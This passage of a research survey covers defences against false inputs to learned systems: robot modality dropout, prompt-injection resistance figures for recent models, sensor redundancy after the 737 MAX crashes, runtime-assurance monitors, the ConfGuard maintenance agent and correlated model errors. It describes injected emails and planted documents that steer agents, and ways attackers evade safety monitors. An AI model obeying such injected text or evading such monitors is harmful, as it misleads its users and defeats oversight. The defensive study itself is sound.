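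Their robot has two arms. Its model reads a written instruction, images from three cameras and the electric currents in the arms' motors, which reveal contact and force. The model learns by imitating 100 human demonstrations of each task. Each training step works as follows:

1. The software hides the input that had the largest share of attention at the previous step. It decides separately for each example, with probability ρ, and replaces everything from that input with zeros.
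2. The model predicts the robot's movements from what is left.
3. The software averages the attention weights over all the layers and heads of the part that generates movements. It adds up the weights on each input to get three shares that total 1, which serve as estimates of dependence.
4. It updates the model using the prediction error and a second term that rewards even shares.
5. The input with the largest share becomes the next target.

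Training lasts 300,000 steps. The probability ρ starts at zero, reaches 0.6 at step 60,000 and falls back to zero over the last 60,000 steps, so the model finishes training with all inputs present.

The second term uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three shares, the loss is

prediction error − 0.001 × H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃).

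H is zero when one input gets all the attention and reaches its maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10, when each input gets a third. Subtracting H from the loss therefore encourages the model to spread its attention.

At the end of training, vision had 37% of the attention, motor currents 34% and language 29%. With random dropout and no entropy term, vision had 95%.

### What happened when the robot lost its cameras

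Shikada and colleagues tested six tasks, with five trials per task for each method and condition. The robot plans its movements in short batches. In the vision-loss condition, each batch had a 10% chance of coming from a model that received no camera images. The table gives successes out of five, first with working cameras and then with vision loss. The researchers did not test random dropout with vision loss because it had already failed most tasks with working cameras.

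| Task | Ordinary training | Targeted dropout | Random dropout, working cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a bottle upright | 2 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 |
| Throw away trash | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 → 0 | 3 → 5 | 3 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 → 2 | 15 → 15 | 4 |

The difference under vision loss, 15 successes against 2, is unlikely to be luck, because a gap that wide would appear less than once in a thousand such experiments if the two methods were equally good. Results for single tasks are much less certain. For example, the robot did better at pulling out plugs without the cameras than with them, presumably by chance. The new method never closed the zipper, even with working cameras, because it could not grasp the tab. Less reliance on vision may have made precise grasping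 harder, but five trials are too few to tell.

The robot's commanded motion also changed more abruptly than usual when a batch planned without images arrived, by an average factor of 3.1 after ordinary training and 2.3 after targeted dropout.

It is unclear which part of the method helped, because Shikada and colleagues did not train a model with only the entropy term or only their form of dropout. The entropy term alone brought vision's share down to 37% before dropout began. Dropout then lowered it to 19%, but it returned to 37% once dropout ended. The even shares may therefore come from the entropy term, and the robustness from practice without images. Their random-dropout model doesn't isolate either part's effect, because it lacked the entropy term and also chose inputs differently.

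Attention weights are also an unreliable measure of how much the model depends on each input. The entropy term directly rewards spreading attention evenly, so a model could satisfy it by attending to inputs that it barely uses. In this robot, an earlier component mixes information from the images and the instruction before the software measures attention, so some of the attention counted as language may reflect information from the cameras.

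The main limitation for security is that the trials blanked the cameras but never fed the model false images. The blank inputs were the same zeros used in training, so the model had been trained on exactly this failure. Nothing in the method teaches the model to discount a false image.

Balancing a model's reliance on its inputs could help some attackers. Suppose the model's output is a weighted average of three inputs, with a weight of 0.90 on vision and 0.05 on each of the others. Equal weights would reduce the effect of a false image by almost two thirds, but would give an attacker who controls one of the other inputs more than six times as much influence. Balancing an average also can't prevent capture by an attacker who can send any value, although it reduces the effect of small errors in the input that used to dominate.

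### Ranking instructions by source

Developers of language models want a model to rank its sources of instructions rather than depend on them equally. They want the developer's and the user's instructions to decide what the model does, and text from web pages or tools to supply only information. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches the model this ranking through examples.

If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the model should write the summary it would have written without that instruction, and training makes that response more likely. If the user personally asks the model to forward the inbox, it should do so. From many such cases, the model can learn to respond to where an instruction comes from as well as to its wording. The examples must also include tasks in which the user tells the model to follow a document, such as a to-do list,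 or the model may learn to ignore useful instructions.

Like dropout, this training reduces the influence of one kind of input, but it applies only to instructions. A model that follows the ranking perfectly would still pay the wrong account if an invoice contained a false account number.

### How well recent models resist injection

Developers report resistance to prompt injection in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, and some of the tests come from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes further progress in July. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6 give earlier results. Digital Applied (2026) gives a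 figure from the system card for Claude Fable 5, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives one from OpenAI.

| Model | Test | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a screen | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
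| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 5.5% within 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding agent, adaptive attacks | 0.41%, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8 | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2.0% within 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 0% across 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.9% | Cross |

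Resistance improved quickly during 2026. In Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell by almost two thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* compares five models from different developers on one test in May 2026. Attack success rates ranged from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

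The same model can be very safe in one setting and easy to attack in another, and an attacker who can choose between them will target the weaker one. No attack on Opus 4.6 worked in the coding test, but when the model operated a screen, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of scenarios. Additional safeguards around the model lowered that rate only to 57.1%.

Repeated attempts also show that resistance is uneven. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had succeeded independently with a probability of 4.7%, about 38% of attacks would have worked within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The actual figures were 34% and 63%. Some scenarios apparently resist almost every attempt while others fail within a few, a difference that can't be seen in the average.

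These figures reflect all of the model's training and, in some tests, the safeguards around the model, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from teaching it to rank instructions.

### What training can promise

Training can lower the average influence of a bad input, by a large amount in the best cases, but it has not produced a certificate for an agent that reads arbitrary text. A certificate needs a limit on replacement influence that holds for every text, and training and testing cover only the texts that someone tried. The browser test had no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, which would be unsurprising even if the true success rate for similar attacks were as high as about 2%. The test sets no limit on the success rate of new kinds of attack.

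Voting among separate answers comes with a guarantee because it limits each document to one vote, whichever model reads it. Some training methods also come with proofs, as Yang and colleagues note, but this research has mostly concerned models that read a single image. A proof about small changes to pixels would not cover an attacker who can rewrite an entire email.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem", and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved. Opus 5's results make Anthropic's description less accurate for browser agents, but they don't prove that the problem is solved.

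Training is still valuable where other defenses don't apply. An agent summarizing a single email has no other sources to put to a vote, but training its model to ignore orders in the email can still help. How much protection is enough depends on what the agent can do. Suppose an attacker has 15 attempts to divert a $1 million payment, and the success rates in Gray Swan's test apply. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 would cut the expected loss from $55,000 to $20,000, but the remaining risk would easily justify checking the account number against a second record.

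## How many sensors must be sound

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, but a flight-control function that could push the nose down relied on only one. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing then changed the software to compare both sensors. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. Control engineers have worked out how many sensors a system needs to recover the truth and, more recently, how many it needs to stay safe.

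### The 737 MAX accidents

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aircraft's engines were larger and further forward than those of the previous 737, which made the pilot's control column feel too light at high angles of attack, according to the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020). MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

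On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, the left and right sensors differed by about 21 degrees until the recording ended, according to Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610*. The official Indonesian report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that an earlier repair had left a replacement sensor miscalibrated. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019, the two sensors also diverged, and MCAS pushed the nose down four times, according to CAPA's *Ethiopia Ministry of Transport releases report on Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The US accident investigator, the NTSB, concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off one sensor's vane.

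The onboard computer that passes on the readings stops labeling a sensor's data "valid" when it detects an electrical fault. But a sensor with a bent vane or a bad calibration keeps sending plausible numbers, so the computer cannot detect the fault and still labels the readings "valid". Training a model to cope with missing sensors would not help with such a fault.

When a pilot raised the nose with the electric trim switch, MCAS repeated its erroneous nose-down command five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position, so the commands added up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the control column alone.

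According to the Indonesian investigators quoted in AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures* (2019), the design passed certification because the people responsible had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction and had not fully reviewed its other effects in the cockpit. Those assumptions made one sensor seem acceptable. In practice, the pilots were the second check, and they had to work out what was wrong while several alarms distracted them.

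The FAA describes three main changes to the software:

- If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS turns off for the rest of the flight.
- If they differ by less, MCAS uses the middle value of three numbers: the two current readings and its own previous result.
- MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and a limit on its total movement leaves the pilots enough control to keep the aircraft level.

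Turning MCAS off is a safe response because the aircraft needs it only in unusual maneuvers. One bad sensor can stop MCAS but can no longer trigger it with a wildly false reading.

The software still lets MCAS run on one sensor, but only if the computer detects an electrical fault in the other. The FAA accepts this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and because MCAS could then act only once.

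These rules are meant for faults, and an attacker could have slightly more effect than a fault. Suppose the sound sensor rises from 4 to 8 degrees and returns to 4, while a compromised one shows 9 throughout. At the peak, the middle of 8, 9 and the previous result of 4 is 8. When the sound sensor returns to 4, the middle of 4, 9 and the previous result of 8 is still 8. MCAS then uses a value 4 degrees too high, although the sensors never differed by more than 5. The middle value always lies between the two current readings, so an attacker who stays within the 5.5-degree limit can cause an error of at most 5.5 degrees.

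### Why the number doubles

A system's state is the set of quantities needed to predict what it will do next, such as a car's position and speed. Secure state estimation means recovering the state when an attacker controls some of the sensors. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, builds on the work of Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014), who showed that software can recover the state despite q corrupted sensors if and only if any 2q sensors can be removed and the rest still determine the state. Engineers call this condition 2q-sparse observability.

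A small example shows why the number is 2q and not q. Two pipes feed a tank, which overflows if the combined flow exceeds 35 liters a minute. One meter measures pipe A, another measures pipe B, and a third measures the combined flow. They show 20, 10 and 40. At least one must be wrong, because 20 and 10 make 30. If an attacker controls exactly one meter, the possible explanations include these two:

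| What is happening | True flow in A | True flow in B | True combined flow | False meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tank is safe | 20 | 10 | 30 | Combined, showing 40 |
| The tank is overflowing | 20 | 20 | 40 | Pipe B, showing 10 |

If the flows are steady, the meters show the same three numbers every minute in both cases, so waiting does not help. A better algorithm doesn't help either, because any program must respond the same way to the same readings.

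Any two of these meters determine both flows, so the system can lose any one of them, but it cannot tolerate one false meter. The two cases differ in pipe B and in the combined flow, and an attacker can hide the overflow by falsifying only the meter on B. The combined meter still correctly shows 40, but the software cannot rule out that the combined meter is the false one.

The argument works for any number of sensors. Suppose two different states would produce the same readings on all but 2q sensors. An attacker who controls q of those 2q sensors can make them show what the wrong state would produce, while the other q keep showing the truth. The readings then fit the true state if the attacker's q sensors are false, and the wrong state if the other q are false. Both explanations involve q false sensors, so nobody can tell from the readings alone which state is true.

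Conversely, suppose two states both fit the readings, each with at most q false sensors. Then at most 2q sensors are false under at least one of the states, and the rest are correct under both. If those remaining sensors determine the state, the two states must be the same.

When n sensors all measure the same quantity, at least one must remain after removing 2q of them, so n must be at least 2q + 1. Three thermometers can therefore tolerate one false reading, for example by taking the median.

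Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting it. An attack on q sensors goes undetected only if all the readings together match some other state, whose correct readings would differ from those of the true state only on those q sensors. No such state exists if the sensors still determine the state after any q are removed. Two angle-of-attack sensors meet this weaker condition for one false sensor, as do the three flow meters, so both systems can detect a false reading but cannot identify which one it is.

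The condition covers readings over time as well as at one instant. For example, two readings from a single position sensor also give a car's speed. The condition assumes that the software has an accurate model of the system and that readings from uncompromised sensors contain no random error.

### What a safety monitor needs to know

A safety monitor may need to know much less than the full state. If pipe A has three meters and pipe B has one, an attacker who controls the meter on B can hide B's flow, so the corruption budget for the full state is zero. But a monitor that only protects pipe A can tolerate one false meter.

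Al-Eryani proved the general form of this for a mobile network in which a learned controller moves traffic between cells (the areas that individual antennas serve). A monitor tracks the load on each cell and switches to a simpler, verified controller when the network nears overload. This arrangement, called runtime assurance, lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify, but only if the monitor can detect when to intervene. The monitor can tolerate q corrupted measurements without needlessly interrupting the learned controller only if, after any 2q measurements are removed, the rest still determine the safety-relevant quantity.

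The main example has six cells in a ring. The monitor receives six measurements based on reports from phones, which an attacker with phones in the right places could distort. It also receives two counters that the network computes itself, such as how much of a cell's capacity is in use. The number of corrupted measurements the monitor can tolerate depends on what it has to protect.

| What must not overload | Corrupted measurements tolerated |
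|---|---|
| Any of the six cells | 1 |
| One particular cell | 2 |
| Two cells on opposite sides of the ring | 2 |
| Three cells, next to one another or alternating | 1 |
| The total load | 3 |

The total does best because the load changes that an attacker can hide tend to raise some cells and lower others, leaving the total unchanged. The guarantee for a budget of three is weaker, though, because a monitor that checks only the total would miss one overloaded cell among lightly loaded ones.

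The gain also depends on the network's layout. Monitoring only the total raised the budget in 78% of 32 simulated networks, and monitoring a single cell raised it in 56%. In networks where load passes along a chain in one direction, neither change helped.

If the condition fails, a monitor can still keep the system safe by acting on the worst case. It works out every state that fits the readings and intervenes if any is close to the limit. With meters showing 20, 10 and 40, it would shut off the flow. In Al-Eryani's simulation, an attacker controlled two measurements in the network that could tolerate one. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred estimate never intervened, and the load reached 53 times the limit. The worst-case monitor kept it below 60% of the limit. But an attacker can then trigger the backup controller at will by pushing the real load far enough in a direction the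 monitor cannot estimate reliably. The 2q condition therefore matters mainly for keeping the learned controller running.

### Trusted sensors and where to put them

The 2q rule assumes that the attacker could control any sensor. But in the mobile network, an attacker with a collection of phones cannot alter a counter inside a base station, so the designer knows in advance which measurements might be false.

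A monitor with three counters and six phone-based measurements can tolerate two corrupted measurements if any of the nine could be corrupted. If the counters are known to be sound, it can tolerate all six phone-based measurements being corrupted, because the counters alone are enough to determine the load on every cell. Load that one cell sheds moves to its neighbors, so over time each counter also provides information about the cells around it.

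With only two counters, the same knowledge left the budget at one. The counters could not determine all the loads on their own, so the monitor still needed the phones.

The placement of sensors can matter as much as their number. With two counters next to each other, the system tolerated two corrupted measurements anywhere in it, but with two on opposite sides of the ring, it tolerated only one. The ring's symmetry explains this if each counter measures its own cell. Suppose that, going around the ring, the loads differ from their targets by 0, +1, +1, 0, −1 and −1. The first and fourth cells each have one neighbor above target and one below. The neighbors' effects cancel, so both cells stay at zero. Counters on those two cells would never detect the pattern, but moving one of them to the second cell would reveal it.

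Spreading sensors out is therefore not always best, although Al-Eryani warns that another network could favor the opposite choice. In general, at least one trusted sensor must be able to detect each pattern of loads that keeps its shape over time. Finding the smallest set of sensors that meets this condition is hard for large networks, but a simple method that repeatedly adds the most useful sensor found the smallest set in all five cases tested.

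A calculated budget can be misleading if the model comes from measured data. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the ring network, an error of about 0.14% raised the reported budget from one to three. The error broke the ring's symmetry, so patterns that had been invisible now seemed to leave a trace, though one far too faint to detect through real measurement noise. Requiring a minimum signal strength restored the correct answer of one. Error in the attacker's model, however, helps the defender. When that model was off by 1%, the attack left detectable traces in 92% of trials.

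### Monitors that read only messages

One proposal for supervising teams of agents in mobile networks scores each agent by how well its reports match what the other agents expect. Al-Eryani argues that such a monitor has a corruption budget of zero. It reads only the agents' messages, so if an attacker can influence any of them, the monitor has no trusted measurement to compare them with.

To test this, Al-Eryani built a monitor of this kind for five agents with overlapping sets of measurements, and attacked the measurements instead of the agents. Every agent honestly reported what its data implied. The reports agreed well enough that no agent's trust score fell below 0.48, even as the load reached 35 times the safety limit. The scoring did catch an agent that made an ordinary mistake, whose score fell from 1.00 to 0.02.

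The budget of zero depends on the assumption that the attacker can reach every message. If the attacker could reach only one of five agents, and each agent measured the same quantity separately, the 2q rule would allow for two bad agents. Agents that share measurements do not meet this condition, because one false reading can mislead several of them. The proposal sensibly recommends connecting at least one agent to hardware counters that the others cannot influence, and the result for trusted counters shows how to work out whether one is enough.

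### The truthful attacker

An attacker can also change the conditions that sensors measure, so that the sensors report correctly what the attacker has caused. Someone with many phones could create real congestion in one cell, and every phone would then send a true report. Digital signatures do not help here because, as with messages between agents, a signature shows where a reading came from but not why it is high.

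Whether changing a sensor's surroundings deceives the monitor depends on what the monitor is meant to measure. A heating agent is right to turn the heating off when someone warms the whole room. If someone holds a candle under the thermometer, the reading is accurate for the air around it but wrong for the room, so the agent should treat the thermometer as corrupted even though nobody has tampered with the device or its messages.

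Al-Eryani's truthful attacker is similar to the warm room case because the load is real, so the monitor detects it and hands over control in time. In a simulation with individual phone sessions, the network stayed safe when the attacker added up to two sessions per period to one cell, but not when the attacker added five. With five, the monitor still detected the load correctly, but the backup controller could not move traffic away fast enough. More sensors would not have prevented this failure, though more capacity might have.

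The candle is harder to represent by sorting sensors into trusted and untrusted. A base station may correctly compute an average from phones that an attacker controls, so the average is unreliable even though it isn't forged. Al-Eryani suggests giving each measurement a limit on how far an attacker could push it. A designer can then check whether the monitor would still work if every measurement moved by its limit at once.

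### A maintenance agent with two kinds of false input

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) considers an agent that decides when machines need maintenance. A separate model uses sensor data to estimate how many more cycles a machine can run before it fails. The agent reads this estimate, looks up the relevant procedure in a collection of manuals and sends out a work order. An attacker might alter the sensor data or plant a document among the manuals to make the agent ignore a failing machine or repair a sound one.

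#### Checking a machine against its own past

A machine's remaining life cannot rise without a repair, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. ConfGuard uses this to check each new estimate against earlier ones. It takes the last 30 estimates that it accepted for the machine, subtracts the number of cycles since each was made, and takes the median:

expected remaining life = median of (fᵢ − jᵢ),

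where fᵢ is an earlier estimate and jᵢ is its age in cycles.

Suppose estimates made 10, 9 and 8 cycles ago gave a machine 80, 78 and 81 remaining cycles. They imply that 70, 69 and 73 cycles remain now, so the expected value is 70. A new estimate of 20 or 110 would be far from that value. If the gap between the new estimate and the expected value exceeds a threshold, ConfGuard passes the case to a person without consulting the agent. The model's estimates are capped at 125 cycles, so the check allows for healthy machines whose estimates stay at 125.

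The threshold is calculated from complete records of sound machines. If new machines resemble the recorded ones, the check will on average refer at most a chosen share of a sound machine's cases, here 5%, to a person. This guarantee covers only false alarms and does not limit how often attacks succeed.

A simpler check would accept any estimate between 0 and 125, so an attacker could raise a failing machine's estimate to 110, a normal value for some other machine. Arunkumar and colleagues compared the two checks on 10,196 cases from 100 simulated jet engines. Their attacker knew the thresholds and could change the estimate once, by at most 65 cycles. With the fixed range, the attacker could trigger needless maintenance in 53% of cases with healthy engines and suppress necessary maintenance in 15% of cases with failing ones. With the history check, these figures fell to 4.6% and zero, and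 only 2.7% of cases without an attack went to a person.

The history check also worked better than two common defenses against attackers who adapted to the defense in use. A statistical detector of unusual sensor data stopped every fixed attack that tried to trigger a false alarm, but an adaptive attacker succeeded in 50% of cases with healthy engines. Adversarial training of the estimating model let through 3.7% of the fixed attacks and 49% of the adaptive ones, compared with 0.6% and 4.6% for the history check.

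Results were weaker on other data. When engines operated under six conditions, attackers could still suppress maintenance in 9.9% of cases where the engine was failing, compared with 81% for the fixed range. On records from a real air compressor on a metro train, the figures were 18% and 50%.

#### Checking the agent's decision

ConfGuard's other check deals with injected text. A fixed rule converts the estimate and its margin of error into one of three decisions: maintain the machine now, inspect it or do nothing. If the urgency of the agent's work order doesn't match that decision, ConfGuard rejects the order, lets the agent try once more and then asks a person.

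In one example, the estimate is 70 cycles, with a range of about 42 to 98, and the rule calls for an inspection. A planted service bulletin leads the agent to order immediate maintenance instead. The agent still reports the estimate truthfully, so a check on that number alone would find nothing wrong. ConfGuard rejects the order because its urgency does not match the rule.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded when Qwen3-14B, a small open model, acted as the agent. The prompt stated the decision rule in all four versions.

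| Defense | Injected text, changing urgency | Injected text, changing other details | False sensor data | False data and matching text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 29% | 18% | 54% | 67% |
| History check | 26% | 16% | 8% | 9% |
| Decision check | 0% | 18% | 88% | 88% |
| Both checks | 0% | 16% | 12% | 12% |

Each check stops mainly one kind of attack. The zeros for the decision check follow from its design, because an attack here succeeds only if the order's urgency differs from the rule, and the check rejects every such order. These zeros would also hold for a stronger agent, but the other results might change. Arunkumar and colleagues tested only open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

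Used alone, the decision check raised the success rate of attacks using false sensor data from 54% to 88%. Without the check, the agent had sometimes ignored the rule and chosen an inspection, which happened to be harmless. The check rejected that choice and directed the agent to take the action the false data implied. A rule that protects an agent from bad text makes its decisions depend more on the sensors, so the sensors need their own protection.

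#### What still gets through

Injected text can still change details that the decision rule does not cover, such as which part to order or which technician to send. These attacks succeeded 16% of the time with both checks. Adding a third check that tracks provenance reduced this to zero, because it traced the part number to an untrusted document. However, 24% of the attacked cases then went to a person.

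A patient attacker can also get past the history check. Each false estimate that stays within the threshold enters the machine's history, so the next one can go a little further. When an attacker did this continuously, healthy engines received needless maintenance orders in 64% of cases, and the check never raised an alarm before the first harmful order. This attacker was unusually powerful and could plan every step perfectly, so the figure is an upper estimate. But the weakness is fundamental because the history comes from the same sensors, so it provides independent evidence only for the period before the attack began.

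Updating the history only when a person inspects the machine reduced the attacker's success rate to 48% with inspections every 25 cycles. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 66%, slightly higher than without this change, because the history no longer matched the machine's real condition. A reference that the attacker cannot alter would be a better solution, for the same reason that trusted counters help in the mobile network.

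Finally, an attacker can stop the agent from making decisions at all. Arunkumar and colleagues forced ConfGuard to pass 96% of cases to a person by sending it sensor data that always looked implausible. The agent made no wrong decisions as a result, but the maintenance staff had to do almost all of its work, at an estimated $43 per decision. This attack would be easy to notice, since only a few percent of cases normally need a person. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest limiting how many cases each machine can send, but they did not test this, and a limit would require a rule for handling the cases above it.

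## When separate sources share a cause

Voting, trust weights and redundant sensors all treat agreement between sources as evidence. This can fail, as it did in ConfGuard's history check, because a machine's past readings come from the same sensors as its current readings. In a common-cause failure, several apparently separate sources fail together because they share an origin. An attacker who compromises that origin controls every source that depends on it.

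### What redundancy assumes

Suppose an agent asks three records a yes-or-no question and follows the majority. Each record is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Now add a 5% chance of one event that makes all three wrong, such as a bad update to a database they all copy. The probability of a wrong majority becomes

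0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 7.7%.

More records reduce the risk from separate errors but not from the shared event, so the total can never fall below 5%.

| Number of records | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, with the shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Checking each record's accuracy doesn't reveal a shared cause of error. If the shared event accounts for part of each record's 10% error rate instead of adding to it, the majority of three records is still wrong 5.8% of the time, about twice the rate for independent records of the same accuracy.

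### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority result. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Once a version had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

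The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 failed on fewer than 0.1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some parts of the problem caused several programmers to make the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

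Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, objected to the experiment. In *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), he argued that its results came from a "casual programming process" and the use of student programmers. His own method had strict rules to keep the teams apart and was meant to make the versions as different as possible.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had isolated the programmers just as the UCLA studies had. The students were at two universities 3,000 miles apart, and all the correlated failures involved programs from both. UCLA's researchers cited the small number of identical faults in their programs as contrary evidence, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input, and UCLA had not published a test of whether this happened. A NASA-led group that included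 one of the critics later tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also found that they did not fail independently.

Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three gave a wrong majority on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, that number would have been about one. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several diverse versions are more reliable than one good version. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, agreed that diversity can be expected to help, but found no consensus on how much.

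It is hard to measure how often separate programs fail together because joint failures are rare in good software. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 46,000 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for software that must be far more reliable than this, no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently.

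In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

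Failures still overlapped when the language or the agent changed. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among three programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million, a much smaller gain than in 1986. A vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, so although most groups of three never failed, the worst failed on 419 inputs.

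### Language models that make the same mistakes

Running the same check on models from different companies protects an agent less if the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. So as models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

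Voting works badly when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select that answer.

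Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the formula for N votes whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes count as much as 2.6 independent ones, and adding more votes can never raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The formula is exact for averages of equally accurate numerical estimates but only a rough guide for majority votes.

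Measured correlations are often higher than 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different small models' errors in rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 1.9 to 2.5 for three people.

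#### Choosing different models

*Hidden Clones* (2026) found that models' errors on questions about images had an average correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. Mixing families therefore has a modest benefit. All 17 models together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing families may do little for an agent that uses one model to check another. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is

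p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, but keeping it at 0.36 and reducing each checker's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, using classifiers that read the models' internal states. The measured rates of shared error were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another type of classifier, mixing families slightly increased the shared error rate.

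Choosing models by how differently they behave may work better than choosing them by maker. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models this way and compared them with equally capable groups. Majority votes by the selected groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though often by less than two per 100 questions. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. On that test, the selected groups also left more questions unanswered and gave slightly fewer correct answers.

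A designer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a pair of opposite claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", exactly one of which must be true. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In the models' written answers, this check exposed 30–78% of the shared errors. It misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

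#### Why pairs can mislead

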